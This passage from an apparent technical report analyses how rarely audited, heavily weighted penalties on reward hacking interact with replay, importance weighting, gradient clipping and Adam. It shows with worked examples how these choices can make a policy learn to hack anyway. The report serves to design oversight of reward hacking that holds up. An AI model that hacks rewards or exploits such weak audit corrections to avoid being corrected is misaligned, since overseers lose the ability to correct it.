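In all these experiments the labels were already in the dataset, and resampling only changed how often the program used them. Resampling audited episodes within a fixed audit budget likewise means replaying episodes that auditors have already checked, because getting more audited episodes from the current policy would require more audits.

In the 20,000-episode run from earlier, auditors catch about five hacks, each with a weight of 200. Replaying each correction 200 times at weight 1 gives about 1,000 small corrections, roughly as many as auditing every episode would produce. In the one-parameter model where an audit multiplied the distance from the right point by −4.05, a step with one replayed copy multiplies it by $1 - 0.05 \times 2 = 0.9$, which is stable.

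Replaying audited episodes adds no new information. If auditors catch two hacks instead of the expected five, the replayed corrections still add up to only 40% of the intended total. The error also becomes harder to see, since two hacks replayed 200 times each give a smooth training curve.

### Stale episodes

The proof that the weighted gradient is unbiased holds for the current policy, as Moya and colleagues state, but a replayed episode comes from an older one. This mismatch matters most when the corrections succeed in reducing hacks. If the hack rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, fresh batches contain a tenth as many hacks to penalise, but replay still penalises the stored ones at the old rate. Multiplying each replayed gradient by the ratio of the response's current probability to its original one would correct this, but it would also bring back unequal weights.

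According to Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, language models change so quickly during training that stored responses become outdated within a few updates. They deleted responses older than ten training steps, kept every fresh response in the batch, and added half as many stored ones, favouring those with large positive or negative advantages. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks rose by about 0.6 percentage points for the two smaller models and 1.66 for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. The 1.66-point gain is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement. When they mixed fresh and stored responses in a single pool instead, the largest model did worse than without replay. They acknowledge that the replayed part of the gradient is biased and that they do not correct it.

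When audits are rare, a store that keeps responses for only ten steps may contain few or no caught hacks. Their store held at most about 10,000 responses. With an audit probability of 0.005 and a 5% hack rate, that many responses would include 2.5 caught hacks on average, and none 8% of the time. With the 16-response batches of Moya and colleagues, about 96% of ten-step periods would contain no caught hack.

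Results from *DyJR* (2026), another replay method, suggest that the best age limit depends on how scarce the stored data are. Raising the limit from 8 to 32 lowered the average score from 34.1 to 31.7 when the storage rule admitted plenty of responses, but raised it from 30.4 to 31.3 when a stricter rule left too few in the store. Caught hacks are very scarce, which is a reason to keep them longer. But *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that old episodes with high priority can dominate the replayed data long after they have become useless or harmful. It proposes lowering an episode's priority with age, so that even the highest priority eventually drops below that of an average fresh episode.

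The most relevant evidence on stale hacks comes from *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* by Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), who generated a large set of responses and trained on it for 1,024 updates before generating more. In GRPO, a token normally stops contributing to the gradient once its probability moves beyond set limits around its original value. With the usual narrow limits, the model learned little because more and more tokens fell outside them. With wide limits, it learned well at first and then collapsed.

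Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages, which a caught hack would also have. Training had reduced the probability of some tokens in these responses to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Removing only those tokens from the gradient did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. GRPO adjusts each token for the change in its own probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. It therefore keeps training the model on how to continue text that the model would no longer write.

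Their remedy drops a negative-advantage response once any of its tokens has become that unlikely. With it, the method matched or exceeded standard GRPO on four of five models and took about a third less time on average. This would be a sensible rule for when to stop replaying a hack caught by an audit, because it drops the hack once the policy has clearly stopped producing it. Their experiment used each stored response for only one update per stage, so replaying one hack 200 times could reach the dangerous region much sooner.

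### Memorising a handful of hacks

A model that sees the same five hacks hundreds of times may learn to avoid those five responses and little else. Li and colleagues found similar overfitting in translation, where heavy resampling made their model fit the Romanian training data too closely before it had finished learning French. They solved this by resampling heavily in the first half of training and then returning to the natural proportions. In a test with eight languages, this raised scores on the standard BLEU scale by 3.1 points for translation into the rare languages and lowered them by 0.2 points for the common ones, compared with using natural proportions throughout.

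By contrast, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (2017) found no overfitting from resampling on any of its image datasets. In one case the rare classes had a fiftieth of the usual number of images, or about 100 each. That is still twenty times as many examples as five hacks, and photographs of a class may well vary more than hacks that exploit the same flaw. These results therefore don't show whether a language model would generalise from only five hacks.

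### Weights fade over repeated passes

A second problem with replay is that the examples' weights can stop mattering if a network trains on them for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that number no longer had any clear relation to the weights.

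On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models with the same weights but different random starting points. Averaging raised the first figure, since each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote of nine networks. Even so, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random seed.

The effect of the weights takes a long time to fade. In the image experiments, it began to fade well after the networks classified every training image correctly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the predictions under extreme weights took over 100 epochs to stabilise, and developers normally stop after three or four. An and colleagues ran their bank experiment for five epochs, so the weights probably still mattered there too.

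Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show what the weights do in that early period. They trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40, separated common from rare by step 150, and told the rare ones apart by step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model, the speed of learning each distinction depends on how strongly the data represent it, and weights equalise these speeds without changing the final solution.

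### Why the final boundary does not depend on the weights

A classifier with one feature $x$ is enough to see the reason. It has one positive example at $x = 1$ with weight 100 and one negative example at $x = -1$ with weight 1. It predicts "positive" when $\theta x + b > 0$, and training minimises

$$100\,e^{-(\theta + b)} + e^{-(\theta - b)},$$

a simple stand-in for the usual classification loss. For a given $\theta$, the best $b$ makes the two terms equal, so $b = \tfrac12\ln 100 \approx 2.3$. The boundary between the classes then lies at $x = -b/\theta = -2.3/\theta$. The weight has moved it away from the midpoint, towards the negative example.

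But both examples can be on the correct side, and then a larger $\theta$ always lowers the loss further, so $\theta$ grows forever. Multiplying an exponential loss by $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\ln w$ from the example's score. This amount is fixed, so it becomes negligible as the scores grow, and the boundary returns to the midpoint. The return is slow because the gradient shrinks as $\theta$ grows. If training time is the number of steps times the learning rate, the boundary reaches −0.46 at a time of about 7, −0.23 at about 1,100 and −0.10 at about 490 million.

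Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a theorem of Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers on *separable* data, meaning data that the model can classify without error. On such data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on both sides. This boundary depends only on the positions of those examples, which copying doesn't change, so the effect of resampling fades in the same way as that of reweighting. When Byrd and Lipton instead discarded part of one class, which does change the set of positions, the networks' predictions shifted permanently, and adding weights to compensate did not shift them back. If this carries over to audits, only new audits can change the model that prolonged training approaches.

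Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, turned the observation into theorems. For a linear model on $n$ separable examples, with weights between $1/M$ and $M$ before scaling to a sum of 1, the difference between the direction of the parameters after $t$ steps and the widest-gap solution is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\ln n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^*\,\ln t}.$$

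Here $\gamma^*$ is the width of the gap, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the weights $w$ are from $p^*$, a set of ideal weights concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not the solution it converges to. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Well-chosen weights speed up training by emphasising the hardest examples, but an audit probability doesn't indicate which examples are hard.

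If the model can't separate the data, it has to make some errors, and the weights permanently affect which examples it gets wrong. Xu and colleagues prove this for the inseparable part of a dataset. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) likewise summarises earlier findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

### Regularization and a replication

*L2 regularization* adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the parameters, which keeps them from growing without limit. In the two-example classifier, a penalty of $0.001\,\theta^2$ stops $\theta$ at about 7.2 and leaves the boundary at −0.32. A penalty ten times as large leaves the boundary at −0.44. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization restores some of the effect of the weights in real networks too, but they object that a developer would then control the strength of the weighting through an unrelated setting. With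 audits, the balance between a correction and the proxy would depend on a penalty that somebody chose for other reasons.

Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, does not limit the size of the parameters and did not restore the weights' effect. Early stopping preserves that effect by ending training before it fades. In one architecture that used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, the weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs. Their effect disappeared without batch normalization, but Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.

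Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights up to 128:1. The predictions converged at around epoch 230 of 500. As in the original experiment, L2 regularization restored some of the weights' effect and dropout did not. When one class had up to 16 times as many images as the other, weighting did not correct the networks' preference for the larger class, with or without L2 regularization. Vo also trained logistic regression on two interlocking crescents, which a straight line cannot separate, and its boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 epochs. The project was small, with three random seeds per setting, but it agrees with the original on the main point.

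### Fresh episodes

These results apply most directly to a classifier that a developer trains for many epochs on stored audits, for instance to predict which responses are hacks. They do not apply to standard GRPO, which uses each response for one update and then discards it, so the policy has no fixed dataset to fit. The theory also assumes a loss that levels off at zero as the model becomes more confident, but a loss that multiplies a negative reward by a log-probability has no lower bound.

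The deeper difference is that a response doesn't show whether it was randomly audited. Among fresh episodes, an audited hack with a reward of −99 looks just like the 99 unaudited ones with a reward of +1. The policy cannot fit both signals, so the weight still determines which one prevails, as it does with inseparable data.

If the developer stores all 100 responses and trains on them repeatedly, a large model could learn to tell them apart. Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of their training images, and their networks fitted even the flipped labels, after which the weights again had little effect. A language model could similarly make the one audited response unlikely and the other 99 more likely, and the hack would remain. Replaying only the corrections, alongside fresh episodes, avoids this particular failure because the proxy's updates then come from responses that are new to the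 model.

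## Gradient clipping: a threshold that can reverse the average push

Replay keeps every gradient small by spreading a correction over many steps. Most training code already has a cheaper safeguard, gradient clipping. With a threshold $c$, it turns a gradient $g$ into

$$\operatorname{clip}(g, c) = g\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right).$$

Clipping shrinks some gradients and leaves others alone, so it can change the direction of their average even though it never changes the direction of any single gradient.

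### Clipping each episode

In the running example, 99 episodes in 100 push the parameter up by 1, towards the hack, and each audited episode pushes it down by 200. A threshold between 1 and 200 leaves the unaudited pushes as they are and cuts the audited ones to $-c$. The average push is then

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times c .$$

At $c = 10$ the clipped average is $0.99 - 0.10 = +0.89$, whereas the unclipped average is −1.01. Without audits, the average would be +1, so the clipped run learns to hack almost as fast as an unaudited one.

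| Threshold | Average push | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.98 | 0.2 |
| 10 | +0.89 | 1.1 |
| 50 | +0.49 | 5.1 |
| 99 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 150 | −0.51 | 15 |
| 200 (no clipping) | −1.01 | 20 |

After clipping, the average push has the right sign only if the threshold is above 99. A threshold that high lets through pushes 99 times the usual size, so it offers little protection.

In general, clipping reverses the average when it removes more from the pushes that agree with the average than from those that oppose it, and the difference exceeds the average itself. At $c = 10$, it removes $0.01 \times 190 = 1.9$ per episode from the downward pushes and nothing from the upward ones, and 1.9 is more than 1.01. If unaudited episodes push up by $b$, audited ones push down by $w$, and the audit probability $p$ is below one half, the average reverses when

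$$c \;<\; \frac{1-p}{p}\,b \;<\; w .$$

The second inequality holds whenever the unclipped average points away from the hack. The first inequality sets the minimum threshold, which grows roughly as $1/p$. At an audit probability of $p = 0.005$, the minimum would be 199.

With a threshold of 1 or less, every episode pushes equally hard, so the average push follows the unaudited episodes, which outnumber the audited ones 99 to 1.

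### Clipping the batch average

Developers of language models usually clip once per step, after averaging the whole batch. If a batch of 64 contains $K$ audits, its average push is

$$\frac{(64 - K) - 200K}{64} = 1 - 3.14\,K .$$

The chance that a batch has no audit is $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%, and the average push is then +1. One audit makes it −2.14, and more audits make it more negative. Clipping at a threshold of 1 changes all of these negative values to −1, so the mean over batches is $0.526 - 0.474$, or about +0.05.

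This reversal is a narrow one. A threshold of 1.11 would correct the sign, and so would a batch of 69, because more than half of the batches would then contain an audit. Recovering the intended size takes more:

| Batch size | Batches with no audit | Mean push, threshold 1 | Mean push, threshold 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | +0.98 | +0.89 |
| 16 | 85% | +0.70 | −0.63 |
| 64 | 53% | +0.05 | −1.00 |
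| 256 | 8% | −0.50 | −1.01 |
| 1,024 | under 0.01% | −0.76 | −1.01 |

Moya and colleagues combined a threshold of 1 with batches of 16, but no weight in their experiment exceeded 4.

A real gradient has many components, and clipping shrinks them all by the same factor. Suppose every episode also pushes a second parameter, for an unrelated skill, by 1. With batches of 64 and a threshold of 1, clipping now shrinks the unaudited batches too, and the mean push on the hack parameter becomes −0.07, which has the right sign but only 7% of the intended size. The mean push on the skill falls from 1 to 0.54, because in batches with audits, the large correction takes up most of the clipped gradient's length. So whether the sign reverses in practice depends on what else the gradient contains.

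### Why training code clips gradients anyway

Mikolov and others introduced clipping to stop gradients from exploding in recurrent networks, and the language models GPT-3 and LLaMA were trained with it too. Clipping does little harm when the gradients point in roughly the same direction. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) shows that without noise, clipped gradient descent still reaches points where the gradient is zero, and that clipping slows it only while the gradients are longer than the threshold.

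Clipping also prevents the power law seen in the one-parameter model, which arose because each audit overshot the right point and quadrupled the distance to it. With a threshold of 1 and the same learning rate of 0.05, no step can be longer than 0.05, so the distance can't multiply this way. Every clipped step still points the right way, because the audited and unaudited gradients have the same direction.

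The best-known theoretical argument for clipping concerns noise with infinite variance. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, consider the loss $x^2/2$ with gradient $x + \xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and infinite variance. After one step of plain SGD,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{\text{new}}^2] = (1-\eta)^2\,x^2 + \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2] = \infty$$

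for any fixed learning rate $\eta$, however small. They prove that clipped SGD nevertheless converges, at the best rate that any algorithm can achieve. They also measured gradients at the start of training. For an image classifier, the estimated variance settled down as they added samples, but for the language model BERT it was still changing at nearly ten million.

Later work has weakened the case that clipping is the only remedy. He (2025), in *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods*, points out that plain SGD reaches the same optimal rates on convex problems if it keeps the parameters within a bounded region, and that gradient-normalising methods reach them on non-convex problems. Noise may also not fully explain why SGD does badly on language models. *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) cites a follow-up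 by Kunstner and colleagues, in which Adam still beat plain gradient descent when every step used the full dataset and so had no sampling noise.

The infinite-variance argument does not apply directly to audits with a fixed probability, because their bounded weights keep the variance finite at a fixed parameter.

### The trade-off between bias and noise

A higher threshold gives less bias and more noise. Suppose the gradient noise has a finite moment of order $\alpha$, between 1 and 2, with $\mathbb{E}\|\text{noise}\|^\alpha \le \sigma^\alpha$, and that the true gradient is at most half the threshold. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, give the bounds

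$$\text{bias} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^\alpha}{c^{\,\alpha-1}}, \qquad \text{mean squared error} \;\le\; \tfrac32\,\sigma^\alpha\,c^{\,2-\alpha} .$$

The best threshold depends on the length of the run. Averaging over $T$ steps reduces the noise to about $\sqrt{c^{2-\alpha}/T}$ but does not reduce the bias. Noise and bias shrink at the same rate if $c$ is proportional to $T^{1/\alpha}$, and both are then proportional to $T^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. With finite variance ($\alpha = 2$), the threshold grows as $\sqrt T$ and the error falls as $1/\sqrt T$.

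A threshold that stays fixed leaves a bias that longer training cannot remove. Koloskova and colleagues prove this with a function that closely resembles the audit problem. Most examples pull the parameter towards 0, and a rare one, with probability $p$, pulls it towards a distant point $-a$. The rare gradient is longer than the threshold, so clipped SGD settles too close to 0. Over all problems with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient that remains where clipped SGD settles can be as large as

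$$\min\left\{\sigma, \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\right\}$$

up to a constant factor, even for an arbitrarily small learning rate. The same bound holds for *differentially private* training, which clips every example separately and adds noise so that no individual has much influence on the model. Koloskova and colleagues mention earlier evidence that this kind of training affects fairness, because under-represented classes have longer gradients.

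The invariant update of Karampatziakis and Langford also had a bias, but a small learning rate removed it. In the example used for that update, unaudited episodes pull $\theta$ towards 1, and rare audited episodes with weight 100 pull it towards 0. These pulls balance at about 0.50. Clipping each episode's gradient at 10 changes the balance condition to $0.99\,(1-\theta) = 0.01 \times 10$, which gives $\theta \approx 0.90$ at any small learning rate. A threshold of 50 is just high enough to leave the balance point unchanged.

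### Asymmetric noise

The bias depends on the shape of the noise as well as its size. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) proves that if the noise is symmetric, the average clipped gradient never points against the true one, even when the threshold is so low that it shrinks nearly every gradient. Its asymmetric counterexample has three data points, at −3, −3 and 9, and a parameter that should settle at their mean, 1. At that point the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which cancel. A threshold of 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, so the average becomes 1/3 and the parameter moves away from the mean. It settles at −2.5, near the two points at −3.

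Chen and colleagues say that clipping can prevent convergence when gradients form several very unequal clusters. Rare audits produce an extreme case of this. In the running example, one cluster holds 99% of the episodes and the other holds 1%, the two are 201 apart, and no episode pushes up by close to 200 to compensate. Chen and colleagues also found that gradients on two real datasets quickly became nearly symmetric during training, which helps explain why low thresholds often work. This is no reason to expect a low threshold to work here, because the audit scheme creates the asymmetry on purpose.

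Clipping only the noise wouldn't help either. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as an idealised benchmark, since a real algorithm can't separate a gradient into signal and noise. In the running example, the noise is +2.01 for an unaudited episode and −198.99 for an audited one. Clipping it at 10 and adding back the true mean of −1.01 gives an average push of +0.88.

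Nekrasova and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can happen with any fixed threshold. For each threshold, they construct a convex loss with two-valued noise on which the average clipped gradient has the same sign everywhere. On one side of the minimum, it therefore pushes the parameter away, and the expected error grows in proportion to the sum of the learning rates. No schedule of learning rates set in advance prevents this. They also simulated a simple quadratic loss with one-sided power-law noise for up to a million steps. With each of four fixed thresholds, the error eventually stopped falling, at a lower level for higher thresholds. With a threshold that grew with the length of the run, the error kept falling.

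### Thresholds that grow with the run

Several results from 2025 and 2026 give guarantees for the final model of a single run, which is what a developer deploys. Earlier guarantees mostly covered an average of the models along the way. Liu (2026), in *On the Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped Gradient Methods*, proves the first optimal ones for convex losses. Jiang, Bai and Li (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, prove a similar result for smooth convex losses. Both assume that the unclipped gradients are unbiased and that the noise has a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2, and both use a learning rate that falls in a straight line to nearly zero. For finite variance, the threshold of Jiang and colleagues is at least

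$$c = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{\ell}}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{8}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure.

For audits, this threshold is so high that it soon stops clipping anything. If audited gradients have size $g/p$, then $\sigma$ is about $g/\sqrt p$, and the threshold exceeds $g/p$ as soon as

$$pT > \ell .$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of audits when each step uses one episode. For 95% confidence, $\ell$ is about 5, so a run with more than about five expected audits would never clip an audited episode. With the noise of the running example, this applies to runs longer than about 510 steps.

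The protection then comes from the learning rate, which Jiang and colleagues set in inverse proportion to the threshold, so no step can be longer than about 1/650 of the assumed initial distance from the optimum. Convergence theory therefore supports a small learning rate, which clipping was supposed to make unnecessary, but not a fixed threshold of 1 on gradients with weights of 100.

Suvorikova and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion for averaged SGD with finite variance. If the noise also has a finite moment of some order above 2, the effect of rare large gradients shrinks faster than that of ordinary noise as the run gets longer, so in a long enough run clipping may not improve the leading term of the error. Gradients with a fixed audit probability meet this condition. If we use the fourth moment and ignore constants, ordinary noise dominates after about 100 episodes at an audit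 probability of 0.01 and 95% confidence.

Other results assume less about the tail of the noise but add other assumptions. Nekrasova and colleagues require only that the probability of noise above $u$ falls as $u^{-\alpha}$, which allows the moment of order $\alpha$ to be infinite. An audit rule without a minimum probability can produce such noise. A result by He covers tails so heavy that the noise has no mean, but only if they are nearly symmetric. When the mean exists, near-symmetry also lowers the threshold needed to bring the bias down to $\varepsilon$. The threshold then has to grow only as $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$, whereas a one-sided tail, which arises when audits all push one way, requires $\varepsilon^{-1/(\alpha-1)}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, cutting the bias to a tenth takes a threshold about 4.6 times as high if the tails are nearly symmetric and 100 times as high if the tail is one-sided.

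Jiang and colleagues also show why a rule that is robust to outliers sits badly with rare audits. They let an adversary replace up to $q$ of the gradients with anything at all. Clipping still works if the developer lowers the threshold slightly, and for finite variance the leading part of the error becomes proportional to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ell + q}{T}} .$$

In the 20,000-episode run, auditors catch five hacks with weights of 200. If each unweighted correction has size 1, the five hacks add $5 \times 200/20{,}000 = 0.05$ to the average gradient. The standard deviation of the corrections is about 3.2, so $q = 5$ alone contributes $3.2 \times \sqrt{5/20{,}000}$, or about 0.05, to the error bound. A guarantee that holds after the loss of any five gradients therefore has to allow an error as large as the entire audit correction.

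### A test with weights up to 12,500

Suvorikova and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the audit problem. They used a public log of 12.4 million displayed items, which records whether people clicked on each one. The system that chose the items favoured some over others, and the task was to predict clicks for a system that picks uniformly from 80 items. Each record was therefore weighted by the ratio of the two systems' probabilities of choosing its item. The largest weight was 12,500, and the effective sample size was 0.16% of the number of records. Suvorikova and colleagues left the weights intact and clipped the weighted gradients at 5, a threshold they had chosen on separate runs.

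The comparison uses the error that a run exceeded only 5% of the time. At the run length used to choose the threshold, clipping reduced this error to 0.63 times that of plain SGD. In longer runs, the bias from clipping eventually replaced noise as the main source of error. The ratio was 0.79 at 4.2 million steps, plain SGD was reliably better by 8.4 million, and the ratio reached 1.89 at 33.6 million.

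A short training run with few audits is at the early end of this curve, where clipping can reduce the error of the estimated average push while reversing its direction. In the running example, clipping each episode at 10 gives a lower mean squared error than not clipping until there are about 110 episodes, but the clipped estimate's average has the wrong sign throughout that period. An update that makes a hack more likely is worse than no update, whereas in click prediction a somewhat inaccurate answer is still useful.

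### Practical options

A developer can clip before weighting. In the notation of the correction formula, where $b_i$ is the proxy push, $t_i$ the true push and $I_i$ marks an audit, this means

$$u_i = \operatorname{clip}(b_i, c) + \frac{I_i}{p_i}\Big[\operatorname{clip}(t_i, c) - \operatorname{clip}(b_i, c)\Big], \qquad \mathbb{E}[u_i] = \operatorname{clip}(t_i, c) .$$

Clipping each episode's gradient before weighting it gives exactly the same average as full auditing with the same clipping, so rare audits add no bias. In the running example, that average is −1 at a threshold of 1. Clipping the difference $t_i - b_i$ as a single gradient would instead turn −2.01 into −1, and the average would be exactly zero. Clipping before weighting only limits gradients that are large before the weight is applied. An audited episode still pushes by −199, so the learning rate has to be small enough to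 handle the weight.

Separate thresholds let a developer choose how much bias to accept. If only audited episodes have a limit, each unit the limit is below 200 raises the average push by 0.01. A limit of 150 removes about a quarter of the audit correction and halves the average push, from −1.01 to −0.51. This also works for batches if the code clips the proxy gradient and the audit correction separately. In a batch of 64, one audit contributes −3.14. Limiting the correction to that amount gives a mean push of −0.49, and no batch pushes down by more than 2.14. The bias comes entirely from batches with two or more audits.

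Larger batches reduce the bias of batch clipping but allow fewer steps. They don't help per-episode clipping with a fixed threshold, where the mean push is +0.89 at any batch size. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (Nobile and Grohs, 2026) avoids this by raising the threshold within the batch. The $k$-th episode gets a threshold proportional to $k^{1/\alpha}$, where the gradients have a finite moment of order $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$ and the noise of the running example, the thresholds are about $20\sqrt k$, so only the first 99 episodes in a batch can be clipped. The mean push is −0.95 in a batch of 1,024 but only −0.09 in a batch of 64, and below 54 episodes it has the wrong sign. This need for large batches matches the paper's theory, which achieves optimal rates for non-convex losses with batches that grow with the length of the run.

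Nobile and Grohs also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using *gradient accumulation*, which splits a batch into parts that fit in memory. Clipping each part separately worked better than the usual practice of clipping the sum. With rare audits, clipping each part could instead do harm. Splitting a batch of 64 into four parts of 16 and clipping each at 1 would change the mean push in the running example from +0.05 to +0.70. Their GPT-2 experiment had no rare, large weights, and their test on a quadratic loss used symmetric noise.

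Chen and colleagues propose adding symmetric random noise to each gradient before clipping, which makes long and short gradients harder to distinguish. In the running example, normal noise with a standard deviation of 200 and a threshold of 10 give an average push of −0.03. This push has the right sign, but it is so small compared with the noise that estimating it equally well takes about 300 times as many episodes.

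*Normalisation* divides each batch's gradient by its length, so that every batch moves the parameters equally far. In one dimension, this keeps only the gradient's sign. The mean push is +0.05 for batches of 64, as with clipping at 1, and −0.88 for batches of 1,024. Normalisation needs no threshold, but it discards the size of the weight. In a batch of 64 with one audit, an audited push of −64 has the same effect as one of −200 or −2,000.

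## Adam: when the optimizer shrinks the rare large gradient

Like clipping, Adam rescales gradients, but it uses a divisor that follows their recent size instead of a fixed threshold. A rare large gradient increases its own divisor, which then shrinks as small gradients arrive. If the large gradients are audit corrections, Adam can therefore move a parameter towards the hack even though the gradients it receives are unbiased.

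### The update

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. If $u_t$ is the push at update $t$, then

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,u_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,u_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon} .$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero. Most versions also correct both averages for starting at zero. The setting $\beta_1$ controls the *momentum* $m_t$, and $\beta_2$ controls the divisor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 as the typical value of $\beta_1$, and 0.95 or 0.999 for $\beta_2$. An average with setting $\beta$ mostly reflects the last $1/(1-\beta)$ updates, which is about 20 for 0.95 and about 1,000 for 0.999.

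If every gradient is the same, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ has magnitude 1 and the parameter moves by one learning rate per update. Multiplying all the gradients by 100 doesn't change the update, so under Adam a weight shared by every gradient has no effect, and only relative differences between gradients matter.

### A counterexample with unbiased gradients

The 2014 paper that introduced Adam included a proof of convergence for convex problems. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, found an error in the proof, which assumes that the effective learning rate $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ never rises. The rate rises whenever a large gradient fades from the average.

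Their stochastic counterexample has one parameter $x$ between −1 and 1. At each update, the gradient of the loss is

$$g_t = \begin{cases} C & \text{with probability } p = \dfrac{1+\delta}{C+1},\\[1ex] -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average gradient is $\delta > 0$, so the loss is lowest at $x = -1$. Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, Adam fails to converge to this point if $C$ is large enough. In their simulation, the gradient was 1,010 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise, and Adam moved to $x = 1$, where the loss is highest.

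The running example belongs to the same family, with $C = 200$ and $\delta = 1.01$, which gives $p = 2.01/201 = 0.01$. Audited episodes push down by 200, and the rest push up by 1.

The proof is easiest to follow without momentum ($\beta_1 = 0$). The average step, in units of the learning rate, is then

$$-\,p\,\frac{C}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)C^2}} \;+\; (1-p)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)}} ,$$

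averaged over the divisor's previous value $v$. The large gradient's own square appears under the first root, so however large $C$ is, the first term cannot exceed $p/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ in size. The second term has no such limit. The average of $v$ is about $(1+\delta)C$, which makes the second term at least roughly $1/\sqrt{(1+\delta)C}$. As $C$ grows and $p$ shrinks to match, the correct movement falls in proportion to $1/C$ and the wrong movement only in proportion to $1/\sqrt C$, so the wrong movement eventually wins.

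In the running example with $\beta_2 = 0.95$, these bounds are enough to show that the wrong movement is larger than the correct movement. The correct movement is at most 0.045 per update, and the wrong movement is at least 0.051.

### One audit in every 100 updates

Exact figures are available if the audits come at regular intervals. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *AdaShift*, give a formula for the divisor in this case. With one gradient of size $C$ at the start of every $d$ updates and gradients of size 1 in between, the value of $v$ at the $i$-th update of a cycle settles at

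$$v_i = 1 + A\,\beta_2^{\,i-1}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad A = \frac{(C^2-1)(1-\beta_2)}{1-\beta_2^{\,d}} .$$

For $C = 200$, $d = 100$ and no momentum, the audited update moves the parameter down by $200/\sqrt{v_1}$ learning rates, and the other 99 move it up by $1/\sqrt{v_i}$ each:

| $\beta_2$ | Movement down per cycle | Movement up per cycle | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 34.1 | 31.0 up |
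| 0.95 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.7 up |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 2.8 down |
| 0.999 | 9.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 down |

At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the divisor $\sqrt{v_i}$ stays between about 19.5 and 20.5 throughout the cycle, so Adam behaves like plain gradient descent with a smaller learning rate. At 0.95, the divisor is 45 at the audit and falls to 3.7 by the end of the cycle, so the last few unaudited pushes count about twelve times as much, relative to their size, as the audited one. The direction changes at a $\beta_2$ of about 0.975.

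Random audits cause more trouble for Adam because long gaps let the divisor fall further. If each update has an independent 1% chance of an audit and $\beta_2$ is 0.95, the average movement over 100 updates is about 4 down and 32 up. At 0.99, it is 7.4 down and 7.1 up, so the net movement is only just in the right direction. Repeating the calculation for smaller audit probabilities $p$ shows that, in this example, $\beta_2$ must be above roughly $1-p$ so that the divisor's average covers at least the typical gap between audits. With one update in 1,000 audited, even 0.999 is borderline.

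The start of a run is a problem at any $\beta_2$. Before the first audit, the divisor reflects only pushes of size 1, so each update moves the parameter up by a full learning rate. If the first audit comes at update 100, the parameter has moved up by 99 learning rates. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, each later cycle undoes fewer than five of these, so recovery takes about 2,000 updates. Learning-rate warm-up, which starts a run with very small steps, would limit this early movement.

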